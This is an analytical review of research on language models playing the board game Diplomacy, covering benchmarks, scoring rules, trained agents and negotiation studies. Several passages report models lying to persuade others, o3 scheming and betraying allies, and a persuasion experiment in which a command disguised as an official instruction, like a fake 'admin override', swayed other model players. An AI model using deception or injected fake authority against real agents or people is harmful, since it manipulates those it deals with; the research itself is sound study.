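The results Every published included no error bars and no table showing which model played which country. Duffy and colleagues later cited the high variance of matches as one reason Diplomacy had been so hard to study, and they fixed the country and the opponents in their benchmark.

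### Later contests

In August 2025, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* announced a "Battle of the Bots" for the following month, with a $1,000 prize. Human contestants would write the instructions for a model, lock them in and watch it play. The invited contestants included Diplomacy champions and International Mathematical Olympiad winners. At the time of the October interview, the event either had not yet taken place or had only just done so. Duffy wondered whether knowledge of the game would matter more than skill at writing prompts, or whether someone would win by having their model send the others a fake "admin override" ordering them to treat it as an ally.

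The experiment could have shown how much of a model's play comes from its instructions, but Good Start Labs does not seem to have published a result. Its GitHub page, *AI Research Through Gaming*, advertises tournaments and leaderboards but doesn't name any winners. The code is public on GitHub, where other developers have made 88 copies of it.

The company did produce Diplomacy Arena, a set of three leaderboards for how well models perform, how often they betray allies and how much a change of prompt affects them. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the best performance score for each of 15 models:

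| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 60% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 58% | o3, Grok 4 Fast |
| 57% | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 54% | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
| 53% | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 |
| 49% | Hermes 4 405B |
| 45% | o4-mini |
| 41% | GPT-OSS-120B |
| 38% | Llama 4 Maverick |
| 33% | GPT-5 Nano |
| 31% | AFM-4.5B |

These are scores on a scale from 0 to 100%, not shares of games won. The page doesn't list the opponents or the number of games behind each score. Taking each model's best result also favours models that had more attempts. If each score came from 20 games, the number in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, and a model's results had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be about 4.5 points (20/√20). The top six models lie within five points of each other, so their order could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the small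 models at the bottom is probably real.

In Good Start Labs' ranking, newer Claude models are close to o3, so whatever kept Claude from winning in June did not hold its successors back. Llama 4 Maverick, whose scheming Duffy had admired, is third from the bottom. The ranking calls for some caution because by October Good Start Labs was a business that had evaluated models for OpenAI and Cohere, and it ranks OpenAI's models.

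Softmax's Cogplomacy, which appears to run on its own code, comes closest to carrying out the plan for the Battle of the Bots. Claude plays every seat, and the entrants differ only in their human-written prompts. The players know each other only by country, so they can't identify allies or rivals from earlier games. At one point in 2026, the league had reached round 475, and an entry called Beta led with a rating of 1158, while the last of the seven had 850. Playing so many rounds evens out much of the luck that affects Every's results, but because every seat uses the same model, the ratings compare prompts rather than models.

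## How strong are they without a planning engine?

In the public games of June 2025, the models and their countries changed from game to game, so a good result could be due to good play or to an easy country and weak neighbours. Duffy and colleagues removed most of this variation in their benchmark. Each model plays 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and play stops at the end of the game year 1925.

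### The game score

Weak models may never reach 18 centres, so counting wins would not separate them. Duffy and colleagues instead give every game a single number:

Game score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the model is eliminated, or the last possible year, Y_max, if it survives. SC is its number of supply centres at that point. W is 1 if the model wins and 0 otherwise, and Y_win is the year it wins. The published averages lie between 29 and 42, which implies that years count from 1900, so 1925 is 25, since calendar years would put nearly every score above 1900.

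| France's result | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with 10 centres | 25 + 10 | 35 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centres | 25 + 17 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1920 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 5 | 48 |

In the last row, the winner gets full credit for surviving to 1925, although the game ended in 1920, plus a bonus for winning five years early.

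The score gives little weight to winning itself. A model that finishes with 17 centres gets only one point less than a model that wins in the final year, even though the instructions for writing orders set a target of 18 centres, with the words "Nothing else will do." Most of the points come from surviving. A model that always survived and finished with an average of 4.9 centres, an equal share of the 34 among seven players, would score about 30.

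### Scores and model size

Duffy and colleagues published scores for twelve models alongside ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The sizes in this table are the totals the developers announced.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Arena rating | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | unpublished | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
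| Kimi-K2 | about 1,000 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unpublished | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | unpublished | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 111 | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | unpublished | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
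| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 24 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| gemma-3-12b | 12 | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The ± figures have no label, but they are almost certainly 95% confidence intervals, because intervals of this width would give the same p-value that Duffy and colleagues report for the gap between o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. That p-value is 0.79, which means that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about four times out of five.

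o3's lead over Llama-3.3-70B, in sixth place, could also be luck (p ≈ 0.13 on the same assumption), so the top six models might belong in almost any order. It would take about 70 games each to have a good chance of separating those two, at a cost of almost $900 for o3's games alone. Separating o3 from Kimi-K2, if they differ at all, would take more than 2,000 games each. But o3's lead of 5.8 points over Qwen3-235B is much too large to put down to chance, and so are its leads over the five models below that. The bottom four score between 29 and 33, close to the 30 or so of an average player, so they may be little better than the Devstral-Small copies they played against.

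Duffy and colleagues conclude that larger models play better. Results for the eight models with published sizes support this fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between size and score. The exception is Llama-3.3-70B, which beat Qwen3-235B, a model more than three times its size, by 2.7 points. That gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.1), but Llama's 5.3-point lead over Cohere's Command A, which is also larger, almost certainly isn't. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama-3.3-70B uses all 70 billion, which may partly explain the first gap. It can't explain the second, because Command A also uses all of its parameters. Size seems to matter across the whole range, but it is a poor guide to which of two particular models will play better.

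The paper's size classes are less helpful. Kimi-K2 is in the middle group, although it is the largest model in the table with a published size, and Llama-3.3-70B is among the small ones.

The paper also remarks that the models differ less at Diplomacy than on ordinary language tests, and suggests that strategic reasoning may stop improving at a fairly small model size. The scoring rule is a simpler explanation, because every model that survives gets 25 points. Without those points, o3 would score 16.2 and gemma-3-12b would score 4.4, a ratio of about 3.7 to one.

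The correlation between game scores and Arena ratings is 0.65, but with only twelve models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation also depends heavily on the five models rated above 1390. Among the other seven it is about −0.5, though their ratings are too close together for this to mean much. The benchmark probably measures some of what people value in a chat model, but an Arena rating is not much use for predicting which of two mid-range models will play better.

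All these scores also depend on the baseline prompts. In a separate test, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompts and 9 of 10 with prompts that pushed it to attack. If the prompts made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time. Better prompts may improve results as much as a better model does, at least against weak opponents.

### Training a model on the game

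Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, took a small general-purpose model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and trained it to play no-press Diplomacy. The main difficulty is the number of possible moves. A unit has about 26 possible orders, so a player with ten units has around 10¹⁴ combinations to choose from. DipLLM picks the orders one unit at a time, and each prompt lists the orders it has already chosen. In symbols, the probability of a full set of orders a₁ to a_D in position s is

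π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_D−1)

The model compares at most a few dozen options at a time, but it can still coordinate its units because it has the earlier units' orders when it chooses the next one.

DipLLM's training data came from games played by DipNet, the older no-press network. A search algorithm from the same family as Cicero's estimated a value, Q, for the orders in those games. Training then made DipLLM more likely to give the recorded orders, weighting each by exp(Q) so that orders with higher estimated values counted for more. DipLLM therefore learned from a planning engine, although it can play without one. Xu and colleagues estimated from computing use that it needed 1.5% as much data as Cicero.

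In a pool of trained programs, DipLLM took 23.0% of the points and Cicero 20.8%, under the same sum-of-squares scoring used in Cicero's games against humans. An equal share is 14.3%. This version of Cicero ran without messages or search, so the result does not compare DipLLM with the full system. Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did use search.

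An appendix table makes that second result less certain, because it gives DipLLM a win rate of 13.1% without search, slightly below an equal share. The table's caption names Cicero as the opponent, while the text names DipNet. Cicero seems more likely, because DipLLM won 25.2% of its games against six DipNets in another test. DipLLM is probably about as good as Cicero at no-press Diplomacy, but it is harder to establish that it is clearly better.

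The more useful result for judging chat models is another appendix table, in which DipLLM played in a pool with three models that had no Diplomacy training:

| Model | Share of points | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| o3-mini | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 1.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 came close to winning several of Every's public games, but here a far smaller model with the right training far outperformed it. This suggests that tactical play in the public games was weak, though the models might have narrowed the gap here if they had been able to talk.

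Results also depend heavily on how the software asks for orders. Without any training, Llama 3 took 0.2% of the points against six DipNets and never won when it had to write all its orders at once. When it chose an order for one unit at a time, it took 9.9% of the points and won 6.7% of its games, and training raised these figures to 29.4% and 25.2%. Duffy and colleagues' harness asks for all the orders together, so their benchmark may understate what small models could do with a different prompt.

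### Giving a model a memory of earlier games

In *Richelieu*, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to match Cicero in the full-press game without human game data. They describe no step that changes the underlying model, which was GPT-4 in the main tests, although they often write of "training" their agent. Richelieu plays all seven countries in games against itself and stores each position, its goal at the time, the messages, the moves and a later assessment of how well the goal worked. When a similar position comes up, the software adds those records to the prompt. This makes Richelieu closer to an off-the-shelf model with a large file of notes, although Duffy and colleagues count it among the systems that need training on the game.

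Each turn, Richelieu works through several prompts. It first judges what the other countries want and which are possible allies. It then sets a short-term goal and revises it in light of its records. Next, it negotiates, checking whether each message it receives fits its assessment of the sender. Finally, it writes its orders. The instructions also contain strategic advice, such as stopping any one country from growing too strong.

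Guan and colleagues give an example of how the records changed Richelieu's play. Before the self-play games, Richelieu, playing France, rejected a truce with Austria and kept attacking while Russia went on to win. In a similar position afterwards, it identified Russia as the main threat, offered Austria peace and agreed to exchange Naples and Munich, and it finished with the most supply centres.

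Richelieu played against Cicero with three or four copies of each program in every game. It won 6.7% to 6.8% of the time per seat, and Cicero won 6.0% to 6.1%. If each set had 1,000 games, the usual number in the paper, this difference could be chance. Many games ended without a winner, and Richelieu was more often the leader in those. Counting both wins and leads in unwon games, Richelieu came first in about 15% of its seats and Cicero in about 13%, a difference less likely to be chance.

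The Richelieu paper also tests which of the agent's parts matter by removing them. The table shows the results for three copies of GPT-4 against four Ciceros, and each row adds one part to those above it. A country is defeated if it loses every centre or another country wins.

| What GPT-4 had | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| No added parts | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Judging the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
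| Setting short-term goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| A fixed procedure for negotiating | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Reflection on its records | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Records from self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The first row is the most direct evidence of how an off-the-shelf model does against Cicero in full-press Diplomacy, and the result is about as bad as it can be. But setting goals produces the largest gain in wins and takes only an extra prompt. The 2025 harness already has models keep goals and rate the other players, so GPT-4 would probably do better in it than the first row suggests.

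Xu and colleagues give some reason to doubt how well this works. They built a prompt-based agent with Richelieu's main techniques to play against DipLLM, and it played so badly that they left it out of their main comparison. This was only a partial replication, since the game was no-press, they don't mention the self-play records, and the underlying model may have been weaker than GPT-4. Still, an independent group used similar prompts and produced a player nowhere near Cicero's level.

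### Why Cicero won

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero's strength came mostly from its moves. If it had come mainly from talking, a modern chat model might have a good chance against Cicero. The researchers had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages and four unable to. Those three sent Cicero's normal messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

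The content of the messages made almost no difference. Discussing only moves, the best condition, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). But the players were copies of one program with the same planning engine, and they may have predicted each other well enough to need little discussion. Players who think differently from each other could benefit more from it.

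Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with humans, who knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players were equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average, and the chance of it winning at least 20 would have been about 1%.

Cicero won despite being less persuasive than the human players. Players entered their planned orders before each negotiation, so the researchers could see when a suggestion changed a player's mind. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Humans suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They also lied to Cicero more, marking about 5.3% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other humans.

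Cicero's excuses for missed messages may have won it some goodwill, but the experiments make it unlikely that talk explains most of its success.

Search can also find moves that people avoid. Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program from the same year as Cicero, often abandoned areas that humans consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend, according to Zijlstra, the expert who worked on Cicero, as reported by Dharna and colleagues. Zijlstra still won't play its full opening as Germany, which relies uncomfortably heavily on one alliance. A chat model that learned the game from what people wrote may be less likely to find such moves, since most of those people would advise against them.

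### Humans, Cicero and the other six countries

None of the 2025 results establishes how well an off-the-shelf model plays full-press Diplomacy against skilled humans, against the complete Cicero, or as a country other than France. No published match from 2026 seems to answer any of these questions either. In March 2026, Duffy and colleagues published a version of the benchmark that keeps the same country, end date and weak opponents, all of which they list as limitations.

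There isn't even a good indirect comparison between these models and human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares how people and models negotiate, not who would win. GPT-4's heavy losses to Cicero and Cicero's record against people suggest that a plain chat model from 2023 or 2024 would have lost to good human players. Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has measured how much of the gap they have closed.

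Results against Devstral-Small do not reliably show how a model will do against stronger opponents. o3 and Kimi-K2 have almost the same benchmark score, but Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which o3, playing Russia, eliminated Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, by the end of 1905. In autumn 1903, o3 had demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed although it could have defended itself. This is only one game, but it shows that a model that dominates weak opponents can lose badly to a strong one.

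The choice of France may hide even more. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the average number of centres at the end of their games with humans:

| Country | Humans | Cicero | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

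Cicero led by only one centre as France, but by nearly six as Turkey and nearly seven as Austria. The samples are small, with 14 human players as France and five as England. Even so, a test using only France would have missed most of Cicero's advantage.

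## Does negotiating help them or hurt them?

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mostly because of its moves. A chat model without a planning engine might depend much more on negotiation, because its moves are weaker and an ally's help should be worth more to it. But its opponents can also negotiate with each other and agree to attack it.

The simplest test is to have the same model play the same powers with and without messages. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on models from 2024 and early 2025, alongside tests on planning puzzles, chess and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

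### A screening test with no real opponents

Yao and colleagues first checked which models could play at all. Each model played France, without messages, against six powers that never moved or built anything. The game stopped after 20 years if France had not won.

| Player | Final centres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | won in 7 years |
| Human | 20 | won in 8 years |
| o1 | 18 | won in 10 years |
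| GPT-4o | 19 | won in 16 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | no win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | no win |
| o3-mini | 13 | no win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | no win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | no win |
| o1-mini | 8 | no win |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | no win |

A model playing France could reach 15 centres without fighting, by adding the 12 unowned centres to the three France starts with. A unit occupies each of the other 19, so taking one requires a supported attack. GPT-4-turbo and the five models below it finished with fewer than 15.

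The models were also asked questions about positions on the board. Nearly all could say where units were and which provinces bordered each other, but they did much worse when they had to work out which territories a power could attack and how much support it would need. A model that can't work this out will also struggle to propose a useful joint attack to another power.

### The same games with and without messages

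In the main experiment, between two and five models played the seven powers, so some models ran several. The tested model always had the same seats, and GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o1-preview filled the others in fixed combinations. When messages were allowed, the models exchanged three rounds of them before each set of orders. The prompt included a question about how much the model trusted each power, a reminder that promises were not binding, and a list of options that included spreading disinformation.

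This table gives the tested model's final number of centres, first without messages and then with them.

| Models in the game | Tested model's powers | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1 did far better in silence. On average it lost half its centres when the players could talk, while GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gained one or two. Yao and colleagues tested three more models in the four-model games only. There o1-preview fell from 15 centres to 11, DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0 to 5.

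Each of these numbers seems to come from a single game, because the paper describes two experiments for each set-up, one with negotiation and one without. A four-centre difference between two games means very little, so o1-preview's result could easily be luck, and so could the apparent lack of effect on DeepSeek-R1. The evidence for o1 is better because its centre count fell in all four set-ups. If negotiation made no difference, a given model's count would fall in all four one time in sixteen, and this would happen to at least one of three models about 18% of the time. But o1's falls were also large, between 7 and 12 centres, so the effect on o1 is probably real.

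### Did talking confuse o1?

When o1's orders from all four set-ups are added up, fewer of them failed once it had six other powers to think about. The opposite should have happened if, as Yao and colleagues suggest, intense social interaction disrupts the step-by-step reasoning of models that otherwise plan well.

| o1's orders | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 340 of 451 succeeded (75%) | 227 of 267 (85%) |
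| Attacks on another power's unit | 74 of 141 (52%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Support for its own attacks | 107 of 238 (45%) | 79 of 166 (48%) |

When players could exchange messages, o1 made 68% fewer attacks, and the attacks it did make usually worked. Some of the drop must come from having fewer units to order, but its moves fell by only 41%, so o1 also seems to have played more cautiously. Confusion seems a less likely explanation, although a model could write good orders and still reason badly about whom to attack.

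It may also be that o1 played no worse and its opponents played better. There are only 34 centres, so any that the other models gain by talking must come from another player, and the strongest player is a natural target. In the silent games, o1's opponents had no way to agree that it was becoming dangerous.

If o1's opponents did combine against it, they probably didn't do so through well-planned joint attacks. Across the twelve games with messages, o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave only 42 orders to support another power's attack, and 9 of these succeeded, less than one per game. In the twelve silent games they gave 26, of which 5 succeeded. o1's opponents could still have agreed to leave each other alone and attack o1 separately, which requires much less coordination.

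Both explanations could be partly true. Researchers could separate them by letting the other players talk while o1 stayed silent. If o1 still lost half its centres, its own conversations would not be the cause.

### What the models wrote

For a closer look at the messages, Yao and colleagues had six models share the seven powers for up to 20 years and collected 1,864 messages. A model judge, meaning a language model that labels text, then scored them on six measures:

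- **Alignment:** the share of messages that fit the strategy the model had written down for that round.
- **Acceptance:** the share of its proposals that the recipient accepted.
- **Mutual benefit:** how many proposals would help both sides for each one that mostly helped the sender.
- **Peace:** how many messages urged peace for each one that urged conflict.
- **Perspective:** the share of messages that acknowledged the recipient's concerns.
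- **Conditions:** how often the model made "if you do this, I'll do that" offers.

| Model | Alignment | Acceptance | Mutual benefit | Peace | Perspective | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 67% | 100 | 9.3 | 33% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 99.4% | 48% | 27 | 2.0 | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 99.5% | 44% | 166 | 2.8 | 45% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% | 42% | 5.6 | 0.95 | 21% | 51% |
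| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.6% | 41% | 43 | 0.83 | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 37% | 37 | 3.2 | 33% | 4% |

Over 98% of every model's messages matched its stated strategy. This agreement is expected, because the model writes the strategy and the messages in the same response. The measure also doesn't assess honesty, since a misleading message to Germany counts as a match if the strategy is to mislead Germany.

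The acceptance rate is generous because a proposal can count as accepted if the recipient doesn't contest it. The paper's main text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but the appendix names o1, which would have been judging its own messages. Team members labelled 5% of the messages and agreed with the judge 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the measure, so the judge's labels are probably good enough for a rough comparison.

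o1 was the most successful at getting agreement and by far the most peaceful, and it was also the model that lost most from talking. DeepSeek-R1 urged conflict about as often as peace and made more one-sided proposals than the others. Yao and colleagues think this is why negotiation did it no harm. It is tempting to conclude that o1 talked itself into treaties that stopped it from expanding. But GPT-4o sent more than three peaceful messages for every hostile one and did slightly better with messages than without, so a peaceful manner can't be the whole explanation.

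### Do good relations hold a strong model back?

In Duffy and colleagues' France benchmark, o3 and Kimi-K2 had nearly the same score, but the other players rated them very differently. Players usually rate a power less favourably as its forces grow. Neighbours continued to rate o3 favourably even when it had a large army, but they did not do the same for Kimi-K2.

Duffy and colleagues suggested that good relations might slow a player down by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 should benefit more than Kimi-K2 from a game without messages. They ran the benchmark again in no-press mode:

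| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

They took this as support for the hypothesis. But the lead being statistically significant without messages and not significant with them doesn't show that messages made a difference. Each p-value tests only whether one lead differs from zero, and testing the hypothesis requires comparing the two leads with each other.

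In the games without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 points in the games with messages, a difference of 2.45 points. With 20 games per model, the p-value of 0.021 for the first lead implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the same calculation gives about 2.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(1.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.7 points. This is larger than the difference itself, so the evidence that messages changed o3's lead is very weak (p ≈ 0.37). The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 8, so allowing messages might have cut the lead by eight points or increased it by three.

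If the true difference is about 2.5 points, a good chance of detecting it would require around 200 games per model in each condition, or 800 in total. At the benchmark's prices, o3's games with messages would cost about $2,500. This is a lot for a hobby project, but researchers have since run experiments on that scale. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, 2026) reports over 1,100 games of a different conquest game, with more than 16,000 private conversations.

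Even a clear difference would not establish the cause. The lead could shrink because o3 holds back when other players are friendly to it, or because Kimi-K2 gains more from talking, perhaps by bullying weak neighbours into concessions. The ratings also test Duffy and colleagues' hypothesis only indirectly, because the Devstral-Small copies rated how they viewed o3, whereas the hypothesis is about how o3 treated them. A popular player can still be ruthless, as when o3 betrayed Claude Opus 4 soon after recruiting it in the public games of June 2025.

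o1's sharp drop in attacks is probably better evidence for the idea than the o3 comparison, although it comes from an older model and very few games. A more direct test would use the game records to see whether a model attacks an ally less often than an equally weak neighbour it has no agreement with. The harness already has each model rate the others every turn, so the data for this exist.

### Can a model talk its way out of trouble?

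Duffy and colleagues also used the players' ratings to measure persuasion in an experiment. They set up a position in spring 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one negotiation phase to improve relations. They told the model that it still had four centres and a central position, and that the other powers had been trying to destroy it for the whole game and would expect manipulation from it.

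The researchers also told the model playing Turkey which method to use. The methods included reason, a sincere apology, lying, and appeals to empathy and fairness. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey in 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small always played the other six powers. An attempt counted as a success if another power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

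Lying and apologising worked much better than the other three methods, which had almost no effect. Lies succeeded 11% of the time in both the August 2025 version of the paper and the one published in March 2026, or about two improved ratings in every three trials, with six targets per trial. In a sixth condition, the persuader used a command disguised as an official instruction. This succeeded 31% of the time according to the text, but a figure caption puts its success rate close to that of the best ordinary method.

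Results depended on which model was persuading as well as on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with any of the five ordinary methods.

In this position, Turkey was weak, had no allies and was in everyone's way, so there may have been few true arguments for sparing it. Lies unsurprisingly worked better than honest reasons, since a liar could invent a secret alliance between two of Turkey's enemies or promise help it didn't intend to give. The result might be quite different in a position where the other powers would benefit from cooperating with Turkey.

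It is harder to explain why apologies worked. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Small responds to authentic displays of regret, but the messages expressed regret because the instructions asked for it. Apologies may have worked because they were the most conciliatory kind of message on the list. Models like Mistral-Small are trained to be agreeable, and many are probably more likely to answer "I'm sorry" with a small concession than to concede an argument about supply centres.

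The targets also conceded little. Moving from "enemy" to "unfriendly" counts as a success, even though a power that rates Turkey as unfriendly may still attack it next turn. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a stricter test in their games with humans, where persuasion meant getting a player to change planned orders. Duffy and colleagues could do something similar by running each trial for one more step and counting the attacks on Turkey. They acknowledge that they tested only one target model, so the ranking of methods may reflect Mistral-Small more than chat models in general.

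### What successful human players write

Human games provide far more data on which kinds of message are associated with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses 4,000 webDiplomacy games, selected to include reasonably experienced players. A small model, Qwen3-8B, labelled every message for eight tactics. It had agreed best with the researchers' own labels when they compared several models on 128 messages. The models had most difficulty recognising personal thoughts.

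They then compared each player's use of a tactic with the number of centres that player gained or lost in the same year.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with gains | Coefficient after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses a move or plan | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust with the recipient | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Reports on a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
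| Reasoning | Explains or predicts moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Restores confidence in the recipient's position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | Shares opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive and, with this much data, unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in players' gains that it accounts for, which is less than 6% even for discussing moves and less than 2% for sharing personal thoughts.

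The correlations could also reflect how much players wrote, since people who write more use more of every tactic. The number of sentences a player wrote correlated at 0.83 or higher with their use of each tactic. The last column comes from a regression that is meant to separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of writing more, by comparing the centres gained by players who wrote equally long messages but used the tactic to different degrees. Only discussing moves and building rapport still have a clearly positive association with centres gained.

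The negative coefficients do not show that giving reasons or reassuring an ally causes a player to lose centres. The predictors are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate, and some coefficients may be negative only because others are too high. Reassurance could also be a response to trouble, since people tend to reassure allies whose position is getting worse.

Eventual winners also negotiated more actively. Among players with five or six centres, winners used about 60% more tactics per year than losers with the same number. Comparing players of equal size rules out the possibility that winners negotiated more only because they had more units to discuss, but it doesn't account for differences in skill or commitment. Someone who cares enough to write to every neighbour before each deadline probably also thinks harder about the moves, and would do fairly well even without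 the messages.

### Making models write more like people

The same researchers asked how close models come to this human style. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from the human games and had a model reply to the last message in place of one of the players. The model saw the board, the previous orders and the conversation so far. For each of the eight tactics they calculated how often it appeared per sentence, averaged this over all phases, and measured the distance between the model and the humans:

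distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₈ − h₈)²]

Here m₁ is the model's average rate for the first tactic and h₁ is the human rate. A distance of zero would mean that the model used each of the eight tactics as often as people do, whether or not it used them well.

Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, was closest to the humans. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from them. It differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information, and tended to affirm the alliance without proposing anything specific. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell between the two. All three differed from people in how they used reassurance and personal thoughts. They also expressed friendliness through formulaic assurances about working together, while the humans teased each other, hedged and admitted that a proposal mainly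 suited themselves.

The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases that led to gains in centres. All three moved closer to the human mix of tactics, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The reasoning-trained Llama changed most, but its cosine distance from the human mix fell by only 2.2 percentage points, and Magistral's fell by 0.7. Cosine distance is a related measure that compares the mix of tactics regardless of their total amount.

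A separate count of the models' words gave mixed results. The researchers grouped words by whether they were associated with reasoning, credibility and social ties, or emotion. The ordinary Llama model moved closer to human usage on reasoning and social words and hardly changed on emotional ones. The reasoning-trained model moved closer on reasoning words but further away on social ones. Magistral moved slightly further away on both. All the changes were small.

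This doesn't show that the training made the models better negotiators, because the researchers didn't have them play any games. One of their examples gives some reason to doubt that it did. After training, the reasoning-trained Llama warmly accepted a plan to take Moscow and St Petersburg, and offered to send its army in Belgium and its fleet in Kiel. Neither unit could get there in one move, and Moscow has no coast, so even a convoy couldn't take the army there.

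## Do different models have different styles of play?

In the public games of June 2025, o3 became known for scheming and R1 for making threats, while Claude, according to Every's launch essay, would often "stubbornly opt for peace over victory". These impressions came from a few uncontrolled games. Duffy and colleagues kept the country and the opponents fixed in their benchmark, so differences in behaviour there are more likely to come from the model itself.

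### Hostile language

Duffy and colleagues scored the messages of four models for aggression, using 20 games for each model. The benchmark scores are here for comparison.

| Model | Aggression during the game | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | High early on, level from the middle of the game | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low throughout | 39.5 |
| Qwen3 | Rises as the game goes on | 35.4 or 31.6, depending on the version |
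| Mistral-Small | Low throughout | 31.1 |

Of the two hostile models, one did well and the other did worse, and the same was true of the two mild ones. Four models are too few to rule out an effect, but there is no sign that hostile language helps or hurts.

The scores came from distilbert-base-uncased-emotion, a small, ready-made classifier. Its developer trained it on tweets to recognise sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. It has no category for aggression, so the score is presumably the probability it gave to anger. That is a questionable measure of hostility in a war game. "I'll support your attack on Munich and we'll crush Germany" is friendly to its recipient but uses the vocabulary of an angry tweet, while a polite demand for surrender could easily get a low score.

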